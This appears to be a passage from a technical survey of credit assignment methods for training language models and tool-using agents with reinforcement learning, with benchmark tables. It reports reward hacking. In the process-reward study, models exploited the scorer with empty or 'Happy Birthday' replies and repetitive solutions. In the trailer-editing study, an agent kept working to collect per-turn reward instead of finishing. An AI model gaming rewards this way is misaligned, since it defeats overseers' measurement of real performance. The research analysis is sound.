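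Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. They compared step scores alone, final answers alone, and step scores combined with final answers for a tenth of the problems. The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Step scores only | Final answers only | Step scores and 10% of answers |
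|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

Training on scores for intermediate steps alone worked about as well as training on final answers, and runs that used step scores reached the same accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% of the training steps. When the trainer summed the step scores, which is the standard method, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy had fallen to about 30%, below its level before training.

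Almost all of the combined reward's five-point lead over final answers alone on Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes from AMC23, a small competition test on which the score rose from 60% to 82.5%. On the other four benchmarks, the combined reward averages 46.0% and final answers alone 45.3%. The combination probably does help, because its lead on those four benchmarks is about 3.5 points with each of the other two models.

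PURE also delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. In every run with step scores alone, the model eventually exploited the scorer. In one such run, the process reward kept rising from training step 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had started to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The scorer gave these replies high scores because it reads a solution from left to right and couldn't detect that no solution would follow. The accuracies in the table come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show the later collapse. Checking final answers on a tenth of the problems made training much more stable, but a run with doubled step scores still collapsed after the model began writing long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted.

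### Whether final scores contain enough information

If a final score already contained most of the information in step scores, the expense of collecting step scores would be hard to justify. Jia and colleagues proved a result of this kind. Suppose a dataset contains $n$ attempts of $H$ steps, each with only its total reward. The trainer searches a set $\mathcal{R}$ of possible step-reward functions for the one whose sums best match the recorded totals. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the fitted function $\hat r$ predicts the expected reward of any policy $\pi$ with an error of at most a constant times

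$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $C$, which measures how well the data cover $\pi$, is the largest factor by which $\pi$ takes an action in a state more often than the policy that produced the data did. Any method that learns from existing data with step rewards can then use $\hat r$ in place of the missing scores.

Surprisingly, this works even though errors at different steps could cancel. A function that is 0.3 too high at one step and 0.3 too low at another still gives the right total. But if many attempts reach and leave the same state by different routes, errors before and after that state can't cancel in every combination.

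The theorem has three main assumptions:

- A fixed policy collected the attempts in advance.
- The true step-reward function is in the set $\mathcal{R}$, and each step's reward depends only on the current state and action.
- The data cover the states and actions that the new policy will reach, so $C$ is not too large.

Even then, "no more difficult" has a technical meaning. Under the bound, keeping the error fixed requires a number of attempts that grows with the cube of the horizon. Going from 10 steps to 100 could take a thousand times as many attempts, if the other quantities stayed the same. Theorists consider this growth modest because it is polynomial instead of exponential.

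The third assumption is also hard to satisfy with language models. If the state is the entire text so far, two attempts that diverge never reach the same state again. Jia and colleagues note in their analysis of DPO that $C$ then becomes the ratio for whole attempts. A policy that doubles the probability of the right choice at each of 20 points makes an attempt with all 20 right choices $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as likely. Step rewards face the same coverage problem, so final scores still aren't much worse by this measure, but the bound no longer guarantees that a feasible number of attempts is enough for either.

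The theorem is about the information in the data, which a training method may fail to extract. In the coin-flip example, averaging the updates takes far more attempts than identifying the decisive flip. Jia and colleagues likewise think that any gap in practice between training on final scores and training on step scores probably comes from the algorithms.

The result also doesn't extend to every case in which the model gathers its own data. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, proved that final scores are enough when a single distribution of situations covers everything the possible policies might reach. They also constructed a two-step task in which a learner that sees only the total score needs exponentially more attempts as the number of parameters in the reward grows. With a score for each step, the number of attempts grows only with the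 square of the number of parameters.

### A target for every token

Distillation on the model's own outputs, or *on-policy distillation*, gives feedback on every token without any reward. The model being trained, the student, writes an attempt. At each position a teacher model reads the same text and gives its own probabilities for the next token, and the trainer moves the student's probabilities towards them:

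$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot \mid s_t, c)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

Here $q$ is the teacher and $c$ is any extra information it receives. Supervised fine-tuning also provides a target for every token, but only in situations the demonstrator reached. On-policy distillation provides targets in situations the student reaches, including those that follow its mistakes, much as DAgger does.

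The teacher can be a stronger model or, in *self-distillation*, a copy of the student that receives a hint, such as the correct answer. Ideally, the hint would have the same effect on the copy's probabilities as knowing that the attempt will succeed. The teacher would then favour each token in proportion to how much it raises the chance of success, which is the target that Russo derived for imitating successes. A hint is not guaranteed to work this way, and it may also change the teacher's style or make the teacher skip reasoning that the hint makes unnecessary.

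Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GEAR*, use the teacher more cautiously, only to adjust the size of GRPO's trajectory-level credit. In a successful attempt, tokens where the student disagrees more strongly with the teacher get less credit, and in a failed attempt they get more blame. The final result still decides whether each token becomes more or less likely, which limits the damage a misleading teacher can do. Large disagreements often fall on words such as "so", "but" and "therefore", where the reasoning changes direction, so *GEAR* applies the same adjustment to the passage that follows. With Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, *GEAR* beat GRPO on eight mathematics and tool-use benchmarks, by up to about 20%.

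### An experiment with video editing

Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, compared these ways of assigning credit on one set of long tasks. They built 797 tasks from 49 films and their released trailers, and trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, to edit trailers using software tools. Training used 716 tasks, and the 81 test tasks came from six other films. There were four types of task:

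| Task type | What the agent delivers | Turns before training | Basis of the final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content Selection | A choice of shots | 22 | Match with the real trailer |
| Narrative Sequencing | An order for the shots | 15 | Match with the real trailer |
| Rough Cut | Start and end points for each shot | 22 | Match with the real trailer and a model judge |
| Fine Cut | A finished edit with dialogue, music and transitions | 87 | Model judge only |

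The four credit schemes were GRPO with the final score only, GRPO with a fixed process reward, GRPO with a process reward that fades out, and self-distillation. For the process reward, Gemini 3.8 Flash judged every turn three times as −1, 0 or +1. The trainer averaged these votes, standardised them against other attempts at the same task and turn number, and added the result to the trajectory-level credit:

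$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{final}} + \lambda\,A_{i,t}^{\text{process}}$$

The fixed version kept $\lambda$ at 0.5 for all 50 updates. The fading version kept it at 0.5 until update 20, lowered it to zero by update 30, and then trained on the final score alone. Self-distillation used a frozen copy of the original model as the teacher, with either reference answers or a suggestion from Gemini for each turn.

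The table gives average scores over four test runs of each trained model. The last column is the share of attempts that reached a limit on turns or text before the agent finished.

| Training | Content Selection | Narrative Sequencing | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | Overall | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| GRPO, final score only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% |
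| GRPO, fixed process reward | 0.482 | about 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| GRPO, fading process reward | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% |
| Self-distillation, reference answers | 0.606 | 0.267 | 0.219 | 0.162 | 0.277 | 1.5% |
| Self-distillation, turn suggestions | 0.129 | 0.063 | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.044 | 0.0% |

Finer credit added little on the three shorter types. The fading reward gained 0.052 on Narrative Sequencing and lost slightly on the other two. On Fine Cut, training with the fading reward gave a score 45.4% higher than training with the final score alone.

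Zhao and colleagues suggest that trajectory-level credit worked poorly on Fine Cut because its attempts mix good and bad turns. Gemini judged 17% of the untrained model's Fine Cut turns positive and 36% negative, while positive turns far outnumbered negative ones on the other task types. Their explanation is plausible, but Fine Cut is also the only type whose final score comes entirely from a model judge, so task length may not explain the difference.

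The fixed process reward trained the agent to keep working instead of finishing. The agent averaged 166 tool calls per attempt, compared with 52 when it was trained on the final score alone. Late in training, the process reward kept rising while the final score fell. This is unsurprising because the judge is instructed to give +1 to a turn that finds new relevant information and 0 to routine file operations, so the agent can gain more by inspecting another piece of footage than by delivering its work. A potential-based reward would have subtracted these gains later.

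Fading out the reward kept some of the useful habits. The agent still looked at more images and reasoned at greater length than with the final score alone. However, Zhao and colleagues chose when to fade the reward after seeing the version with a fixed reward go wrong, and they started the fading run from that version's checkpoint at update 20. Each scheme had only one training run, and Fine Cut had only 26 test tasks, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

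Using models as judges adds to the uncertainty. Gemini 3.1 Pro, rather than Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged the final edits, but the two models may share editing preferences that a human editor would not. Gemini 3.8 Flash also used its own knowledge to identify useful turns, so the Fine Cut gain may come as much from training on a stronger model's feedback as from dividing credit better.

Self-distillation gave the most detailed feedback but the worst results. When the teacher had reference answers, the model hardly changed. When the teacher had turn suggestions, the model's attempts shrank from 42 turns to 12, its reasoning fell from 644 characters per turn to 59, and it looked at no images in a third of its attempts. A teacher that already has a suggested action has little need to reason or investigate, and the student may have learned to skip those steps even though it had no suggestion. Zhao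 and colleagues didn't test that explanation, but they found that the average disagreement between student and teacher in an attempt had almost no correlation with its final score (−0.007), so moving closer to this teacher wasn't the same as getting better at the task. The distillation runs may also have been at a disadvantage because they used one attempt per task while the GRPO runs used eight, but that doesn't explain why turn suggestions left the model far worse than it was before training.

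## Agents that act over many turns

Many methods for dividing credit assume that the trainer can return to an earlier state, or that the next state follows predictably from the action. A model writing a proof changes only its own text, so the trainer can have it continue again from any line. An agent's tool calls, such as those of the video-editing agent, change things outside the text, as do its clicks and messages. Applying these methods to agents therefore requires new assumptions or extra mechanisms.

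### Actions with outside effects

A command that succeeds on one run may time out on the next, so how much the chance of success changes over a turn depends on luck as well as the agent's action. The agent also sees only part of its environment. For example, a shopping agent reads a product page but not the stock database behind it.

Returning to an earlier step is also harder. To sample continuations for a coding agent, as VinePPO does for mathematics, the trainer has to restore every file, running process and database that the agent has changed, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Zhang distinguishes three operations that can all look like a restart: feeding the recorded text back into the model, resuming the model's exact internal state, and restoring the environment from a saved copy. Only the last one undoes what the agent did to the outside world. Of the 42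 methods in Zhang's full-text audit, 19 address limits on restarting and 10 address hidden state.

An agent's individual steps are also hard to check. The quality of a search query, for example, depends on what the search returns and what the agent turns out to need, whereas a line of algebra is right or wrong regardless of what follows.

### Two worlds with the same log

Hidden state can make credit impossible to determine, no matter how much data the trainer collects. The table shows the two worlds of Zhang's construction, in which a hidden switch that is on half the time controls whether the agent issues command A or command B.

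| Switch | Command in the log | Result in the log | Other command, world 1 | Other command, world 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | A | Success | B would fail | B would succeed |
| Off | B | Success | A would succeed | A would fail |

Choosing A over B raises the chance of success by ½ in world 1 and lowers it by ½ in world 2. The two worlds produce identical logs, so no critic, language-model judge or human reader can tell from them whether choosing A helped or hurt.

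The example works only if the command depends on something missing from the log. This could happen if a human engineer was also watching a dashboard, or if the log keeps the text but drops the screenshots. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the trainer can record everything the model read, and a random draw from the model's probabilities picks the command. The switch can still affect the result, but it can affect the choice only through what the model read. Trajectory-level credit is therefore still correct when averaged over many attempts. The problem can return when a method compares attempts using less than the model's full input, as some methods for agents do.

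Zhang also proves that running both commands from the same restored state gives an unbiased estimate of the difference between them, as long as both runs follow the same rules afterward.

### The echo trap

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, reported a failure that others have since blamed on trajectory-level credit. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on four tasks with at most five turns per attempt:

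- Bandit, a single choice between two gambles named after professions
- Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle
- Frozen Lake, a grid on which moves sometimes go astray
- WebShop, the simulated online shop

The models had 3 billion parameters for WebShop and 0.5 billion for the other tasks. On Bandit and Sokoban, rewards rose at first and then collapsed. In Bandit, the model initially reasoned about what the professions suggested about risk, but later it repeated fixed phrases. Wang and colleagues call this the "echo trap". Warning signs appeared before the collapse. With PPO on Frozen Lake, the spread of rewards fell sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90.

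Zhang attributes the trap to trajectory-level credit, arguing that this signal is too noisy to separate productive actions from redundant ones. The evidence fits this explanation poorly. The collapse also happened in Bandit, which has only one turn, and under PPO, whose critic gives each token its own credit. It did not happen in WebShop, the most realistic of the four tasks.

Wang and colleagues suspect that training amplified shortcuts in the model's reasoning. Their most effective remedy was to train only on the starting positions where rewards varied most between attempts. On Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping the most variable half prevented the collapse. This filtering does not change how credit is divided within an attempt. *RAGEN-2* (2026) offers a consistent explanation. When all the attempts from one starting position earn similar rewards, the task contributes little to the update and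 the regularisation terms dominate. The model's reasoning then stops depending on the input.

The models' reasoning also became shorter during training, which Wang and colleagues tentatively attribute to sparse, delayed rewards in tasks with many turns. In Sokoban, reasoning shrank from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 steps. But it shrank just as much proportionally in Bandit, from 66 tokens to 18, and Bandit has only one turn, so delay can't be the whole explanation.

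### A critic for whole turns

*ArCHer* (2024) defines an action as a complete message for the critic and as a single token for the policy.

The critic consists of two language models. One estimates the action value $Q$ of a message, and the other estimates the value $V$ of the conversation so far. The target for $Q$ at one turn is any immediate reward plus the $V$ estimate at the next turn, so information about the final result passes back one turn at a time. The target for $V$ is the average $Q$ of messages that the current policy would write. The trainer then updates the policy as if each message were a complete task, with the estimated advantage $Q - V$ as its final score.

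Predicting value once per turn instead of once per token gives the critic a much shorter chain of predictions, with 20 links instead of 5,000 in a conversation of 20 turns and 5,000 tokens. The critic can also average out chance events, so a correct patch keeps its high $Q$ even in an attempt that fails because the test server timed out. But each target depends on another estimate, so errors pass back along with the information, as they did in PPO's critic on long reasoning.

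According to Zhang, in the *ArCHer* experiments, standard PPO with only a final reward failed to learn effective policies over several turns, while the hierarchical method succeeded.

### Comparing actions from the same state

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, avoid the cost of a critic by looking for situations that recur. Agents often return to the same web page or room, and several attempts at one task often pass through the same place. Their method, GiGPO, compares what the agent did there:

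1. The agent makes eight attempts at a task from the same starting state, and the trainer computes trajectory-level credit as in GRPO.
2. The trainer finds every state that appears more than once, within an attempt or across attempts, and groups the actions taken there.
3. Each action gets a return, which is the final reward multiplied by a discount $\gamma$ for every turn between the action and the end.
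4. The action's step credit is its return minus the group's average. The trainer adds this to the trajectory-level credit. Both parts can also be divided by a standard deviation.

Feng and colleagues illustrate this with two attempts that reach the same page of search results in WebShop. In one, the agent clicks the second item, finds it is wrong, goes back, clicks the first item and buys it. In the other, the agent clicks "next page" and never finds the product. Suppose the discount is 0.9, the wrong click comes two turns before the correct click, and the purchase one turn after it.

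| Action on the results page | Return | Step credit | Trajectory-level credit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click first item (correct) | 0.90 | +0.36 | +0.50 | +0.86 |
| Click second item (wrong) | 0.73 | +0.19 | +0.50 | +0.69 |
| Next page | 0 | −0.54 | −0.50 | −1.04 |

GiGPO ranks the three actions correctly, but the wrong click still gets positive credit. The wrong click ranks below the correct one only because it came earlier, and the two would tie without discounting. Discounting would also give less credit to a detour that gave the agent information it needed.

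Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on WebShop and on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as heating an egg and putting it on a table. The results table gives success rates averaged over three runs, for the version of GiGPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Model | Benchmark | PPO | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | ALFWorld | 54.4% | 72.8% | 86.1% |
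| 1.5B | WebShop | 51.5% | 56.8% | 67.4% |
| 7B | ALFWorld | 80.4% | 77.6% | 90.2% |
| 7B | WebShop | 68.7% | 66.1% | 75.2% |

All the methods used the same settings, and the extra calculations took about half a second of a six-minute iteration. Removing either kind of credit lowered performance, so the comparisons at shared states seem to help.

GiGPO depends on states recurring exactly. When no states recur, it has no actions to compare and reduces to GRPO. In ALFWorld, fewer than 35% of the groups contained only one action.

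*Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) argues that grouping by repeated state can also mislead, because it can compare decisions made after different amounts of progress. Two shopping agents may be on the same results page, but one has already ruled out three products and the other has just arrived. If they choose differently because of what they remember, the comparison attributes the effect of the memory to the click. The agent's history confounds the comparison, as the hidden switch does in the two-worlds problem. HGPO, a later method, reduces the problem by also grouping actions according to how much recent history they share.

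### Judging in hindsight

Hindsight methods start from a known result and ask how much more likely an action looks in its light. For a pass-or-fail task, Bayes' rule gives

$$\rho = \frac{P(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{Q^\pi(s, a)}{V^\pi(s)}$$

The same ratio defines Russo's target for imitating successes. In the program repair, the ratio is 1.6 for opening the right file and 1 for the redundant search, so exact ratios would show which actions mattered.

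*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the ratio with the agent's own model. Its method, HCAPO, adds the successful outcome to the prompt and measures the probability the model then assigns to each action it took. This only requires scoring existing text, which takes about 8% of training time. HCAPO multiplies the estimated ratio by the attempt's discounted reward, standardises the result across the group and adds it to GRPO's credit. In successful attempts it sets any negative adjustment to zero.

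The weak point of HCAPO's ratio is its denominator. Tan and colleagues consider $\pi(a \mid s)$ too hard to compute for free-form text, so they replace it with the average hindsight probability of all the actions in the same attempt, which mixes different actions in different situations. Suppose an attempt has two actions, a routine command that the model would issue with 99% probability whether or not it was shown the result, and a decisive choice whose probability rises from 30% to 60% in hindsight. The exact ratios are 1 and 2. HCAPO divides both hindsight probabilities by their average of 0.795, which gives about 1.25 and 0.75, so the routine command gets more credit than the decisive choice.

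HCAPO may still detect wasted steps, since the model assigns a low probability to a detour once it is given the task's outcome. On WebShop, agents trained with HCAPO took about 5.8 steps per attempt, compared with about 7.8 for those trained with GRPO. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the success rate rose from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop and from 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld.

Tan and colleagues took the GRPO and GiGPO scores from Feng and colleagues' paper instead of rerunning those methods. They listed only one version of GiGPO. The other version scored 75.2% on WebShop with the 7-billion-parameter model, higher than HCAPO's score. *GraphHCA* (2026) also identifies estimating the hindsight distribution as the practical difficulty, and proposes replacing the prompted estimate with a closed-form calculation.

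### A critic with access to the answer

During training, the developer often has information that the agent lacks, such as a reference solution. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives this information to the critic. Its benchmark, ColBench, has an agent write a Python function or design a web page for a simulated human collaborator. The first request leaves out important details that the agent has to ask about, and the conversation lasts at most ten rounds. For the programming tasks, the reward is 1 if the function passes ten hidden tests and 0 otherwise.

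Training uses a fixed set of earlier conversations:

1. The trainer pairs a better and a worse conversation about the same task.
2. A critic that can read the reference solution learns to score every turn, so that the better conversation has the higher total. For programming, the score is an implicit reward like iStar's, averaged over the tokens in the turn.
3. At each turn, the agent's model writes 16 candidate messages, and the critic ranks them.
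4. DPO trains the model on a message from the top half against one from the bottom half. The model never sees the reference.

This arrangement suits tasks with hidden information, because the critic can judge a question by what the answer will reveal. It may also reward a lucky guess about a detail the agent should have asked about. With an accurate critic, rewards for lucky guesses would be cancelled over many tasks by penalties for wrong ones, which would occur at their expected rate.

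The table gives success rates on the programming tasks for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4% |
| Fine-tuning on successful conversations | 28.2% |
| DPO on whole conversations | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |
| SWEET-RL, critic without the reference solution | 31.2% |
| SWEET-RL, scores not averaged over tokens | 3.6% |

Without the reference solution, turn-level credit did worse than DPO on whole conversations, so the gain came from the information in the reference, and turn-level credit was only a way to use it. The critic also needed enough data. With 3,000 training conversations, SWEET-RL was still behind DPO. With the larger Llama-3.1-70B, SWEET-RL led DPO by 3.8 points.

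### Testing selected turns

The most direct way to find out whether a turn mattered is to restore the environment and try again, but doing this at every turn is expensive. In September 2026, Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, proposed testing one short passage per group of attempts. Their method, PROVER, works as follows:

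1. The agent makes eight attempts at a task. If some succeed but fewer than half do, the trainer picks one of the successes.
2. A language-model judge, GPT-5.4-mini, compares it with the failures. The judge can search the failed attempts and read individual turns, and it selects a passage of at most four turns that may explain the success.
3. The trainer restores the environment to the states just before and just after that passage, and the current model makes eight fresh attempts from each.
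4. If success is more common from the later state, the difference becomes a bonus for every token in the passage, on top of GRPO's credit.

If three of eight attempts started before the passage succeed, and six of eight started after it succeed, the bonus is 0.75 − 0.375 = +0.375. The judge only selects which passages to test, so a bad choice should waste some computation without adding credit.

Jung and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 4 billion parameters on ALFWorld, WebShop and SearchQA, where the model answers questions using a search engine. The table gives scores averaged over the three tasks.

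| Method | 2B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO with PROVER's number of extra attempts | 53.6% | 59.8% |
| GiGPO | 55.5% | 59.9% |
| Testing fixed passages by continuation | 50.5% | 60.6% |
| Using a judge's scores directly as credit | 54.3% | 62.3% |
| PROVER | 59.4% | 64.4% |

The second row matters most because it shows GRPO with as many attempts as PROVER. The extra attempts didn't help GRPO, so PROVER's gain comes from how it uses them. When the trainer chose passages at random instead of asking the judge, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 59.7%, no better than GRPO, so part of PROVER's benefit comes from the judge's choice of passages. With a locally run 9-billion-parameter judge, the average was 62.8%.

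The bonuses are noisy, and they are biased upward because PROVER discards negative estimates. At a point where the agent succeeds half the time, a passage that makes no difference still gets a positive estimate about 40% of the time by chance, and its average bonus is about +0.1. More continuations would reduce this error but require more computation. The method also needs an environment that the trainer can copy and restore, which is easy with a simulated shop but usually impossible with a real one.

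### Two methods from autumn 2026

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps GiGPO's two kinds of credit but changes their proportions from turn to turn. The method, GACA, measures how improbable each response was under the model's own probabilities and divides this by the average for the attempt to get a score $c_t$. The credit is then

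$$A_t = (1 - \lambda_t)\,A^{\text{trajectory}} + \lambda_t\,A^{\text{step}}, \qquad \lambda_t = \min(0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\ 1)$$

A response of average surprise gets 75% of its credit from the comparison at its state, and one that is at least twice as surprising gets all of its credit from that comparison. The reasoning is that a surprising response more often reflects a real choice between actions, where local credit matters more. But a response may also be surprising only because of its wording.

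The study tested each part with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld.

| Credit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Trajectory-level only | 85.9% |
| Step-level only | 84.6% |
| Best fixed mixture | 93.1% |
| GACA's weights, shuffled among the turns | 88.5% |
| GACA | 96.9% |

Mixing the two kinds of credit helped more than adapting the mixture did. GACA and the best fixed mixture differ by 3.8 points on 128 test tasks, or about five tasks. The size of this difference is uncertain because GACA's score comes from one trained model at its best checkpoint, chosen from evaluations every five updates.

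*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, October 2026) trained agents to answer hard research questions in BrowseComp-Plus, where attempts averaged about 38 turns. An agent working that long runs out of space for its history, so it has to summarise earlier turns. Self-Credit makes it cite the turns that supplied important evidence. The trainer then checks these citations against other attempts at the same question, treating two searches as the same action if they returned mostly the same documents.

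| This attempt | Other citations of a matching turn | Effect on the cited turn's credit |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | At least one other success, no failures | Largest increase |
| Succeeded | None | Ordinary increase |
| Succeeded | At least one failure | Unchanged |
| Failed | At least one other failure, no successes | Larger penalty |
| Failed | Any other case | Unchanged |

Accuracy rose to 40.6% with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 47.0% with the 32-billion-parameter one. GRPO, without summaries, reached 27.7% and 33.3%. SUPO is a fairer comparison because it also summarises, though it gives every turn equal credit. It scored 32.1% and 36.9%.

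Citations alone weren't enough for the smaller model to beat SUPO. It scored 28.9% when the trainer increased credit for every cited turn in successful attempts without checking the others. Removing just the extra penalty for repeated failures lowered its score to 26.5%. Yin and colleagues observed that the model then kept searching and failed to commit to an answer, much like the video-editing agent under a fixed process reward. The test set had only 83 questions, so the smaller model's lead over SUPO with the full method is about seven questions, averaged over three runs.

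### One method in three studies

Each of these methods beat its own baseline, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the set-up. GiGPO is the best example because later teams compared their own methods with it.

| Study | Model | Benchmark | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 77.6% | 90.2% |
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | WebShop | 66.1% | 75.2% |
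| Jung and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | ALFWorld | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| Jung and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | WebShop | 45.7% | 40.9% |
| Jung and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | SearchQA | 40.9% | 41.8% |
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | BrowseComp-Plus | 33.3% | 38.2% |
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | BrowseComp-Plus | 27.7% | 26.1% |
| Yin and colleagues | Gemma4-E4B | GAIA (research questions) | 34.3% | 13.3% |

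GiGPO beat GRPO by 9 to 13 points in the original study. In later tests by other teams, its lead shrank to 3 points on ALFWorld, and it did worse than GRPO on WebShop and far worse on GAIA. These teams may have tuned GiGPO less carefully than the original team did, but a method that needs careful tuning for each task is less useful.

Comparing scores across papers is even less reliable. The GACA study lists its own score of 96.9% on ALFWorld next to 72.8% for GRPO, a figure taken from Feng and colleagues. The study's own model reached 85.9% with trajectory-level credit alone, so more than half of the apparent 24-point gain came from differences in training and evaluation, such as the number of updates and the choice of checkpoint.

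The benchmarks also favour these methods. ALFWorld and WebShop are simulations in which attempts can return to identical states, restart exactly and be checked automatically, so they lack most of the difficulties of credit assignment for real-world agents. Attempts typically take 5 to 20 turns, and in WebShop often only 6 to 8. Several methods now succeed on more than 95% of ALFWorld tasks, which makes it hard to tell which is better. In software repair, where attempts can run past 60 turns and every edit changes the files, two attempts that have diverged rarely return to exactly the same state. GiGPO would therefore have few comparisons to make, and PROVER would have to restore an entire working copy of the software each time it tested a passage.

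## Whether credit assignment limits performance on long tasks

Turn-level methods justify the extra resources they need only if poor credit assignment limits agents on long tasks, and researchers disagree about whether it does. Zhang calls credit assignment the "core bottleneck" in reinforcement learning for language models and argues that it gets worse as attempts grow from one response to a hundred turns. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) makes a similar argument about agents that use software tools. It reports that success drops sharply as tasks require more tool calls, and argues that a final reward gives little information about which call mattered.

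The opposing view is that one final reward is enough if the agent makes enough attempts, the environment is reliable and the base model already succeeds sometimes. On this view, step-level rewards mostly compensate for training runs that were too small or too unstable.

### Outcome rewards on AppWorld

*Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defends the second position with an experiment on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday applications. The agent writes and runs Python code for dozens of turns, and tests check the final state of the applications. Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, on 90 tasks. An attempt received a reward of 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise, and GRPO applied the resulting credit to every token the model wrote in that attempt.

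Pu and colleagues blame earlier disappointing results partly on groups of attempts that were too small. On hard tasks, these groups often contained no success, so GRPO learned nothing from them. If a model solves a task 5% of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 34% chance of containing both a success and a failure, compared with 81% for a group of 32. Pu and colleagues therefore used groups of 32.

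The other fault, which they call policy drift, occurs when a model trains repeatedly on the same few tasks and stops trying different approaches. To counter this, they made only one update from each batch of attempts and penalised the model for moving away from its original version. Without the penalty, the variety of the model's output collapsed after about 70 updates and its score on development tasks levelled off at 81.6%, whereas the score reached 87.3% with the penalty.

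The table gives success rates averaged over four test runs. The challenge set includes applications that were absent from training.

| Model | Limits during the test | Normal test set | Challenge test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 100 turns, 61,000 tokens | 32.4% | 19.7% |
| Trained | 50 turns, 32,000 tokens | 79.5% | 54.6% |
| Trained | 100 turns, 61,000 tokens | 83.2% | 66.1% |

A single run of the trained model scored 86.9% on the normal set, which put it at the top of the public leaderboard in February 2026. Two methods with finer credit, GVPO and SALT, had reached 72.6% and 66.2%, but they trained an older model, so their lower scores are weak evidence about the value of finer credit. LOOP, which gives each attempt one score, is a better comparison for them because it trained the same older model, and it also reached 72.6%.

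Pu and colleagues then retrained the model six times, changing one part of the method each time.

| Change | Effect on success rate (points) |
|---|---|
| Two updates from each batch instead of one | −17.4 |
| Groups of 8 instead of 32 | −16.4 |
| No penalty for moving away from the original model | −7.0 |
| Hardest training tasks removed | −6.0 |
| Less weight for each token of a long attempt | −5.4 |
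| Partial reward for passing some of the tests | −1.8 |

The result for group size fits both positions. Pu and colleagues see it mainly as evidence that small groups too often lack a success or a failure. But groups of eight also leave a quarter as many attempts to average over, which doubles the noise from giving every action the same credit. So more attempts would also help if poor credit assignment were what limited performance.

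The partial reward doesn't test finer credit either, because it is still one score for the whole attempt. None of the six variants gave different turns different credit. The experiment shows that a final reward can take a small model from 22.8% to 79.5% on attempts of up to 50 turns, but leaves open whether better credit would have reached 79.5% with fewer attempts. Jung and colleagues compared extra attempts with better credit on shorter tasks, and found that extra attempts did not improve GRPO's results, while testing selected passages helped.

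Each of the 90 training updates used 32 attempts at each of the 90 tasks, or 259,200 attempts in all. At 32,000 tokens each, these attempts used at most about 8 billion tokens. The same number of attempts at 500,000 tokens each, which software repair can reach, would use about 130 billion. Exploring widely is a practical substitute for accurate credit assignment only when each attempt takes little compute.

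Pu and colleagues also claim that training gave the model abilities that repeated sampling can't reach. Their evidence is that one run of the trained model solved more tasks than the untrained model solved at least once in four tries (58.9%). Four tries is a weak test, given that the model made 2,880 attempts at each task during training.

They applied the same principles to software repair, using Qwen3.5-9B with groups of 16 attempts of up to 80 turns each. The success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 31.3% to 47.9%, although the training tasks came from different software projects. The reward was no longer just pass or fail, since attempts that produced no usable patch scored −0.2, which distinguished them from attempts with a wrong patch.

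### Changing one factor at a time

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran more controlled comparisons on TravelPlanner, a simulation in which the agent searches for transport, hotels and restaurants, then writes an itinerary that must be sensible and fit the traveller's budget and preferences. They fine-tuned three Qwen2.5 models on successful attempts by a stronger model, then trained them with GRPO on 1,000 tasks.

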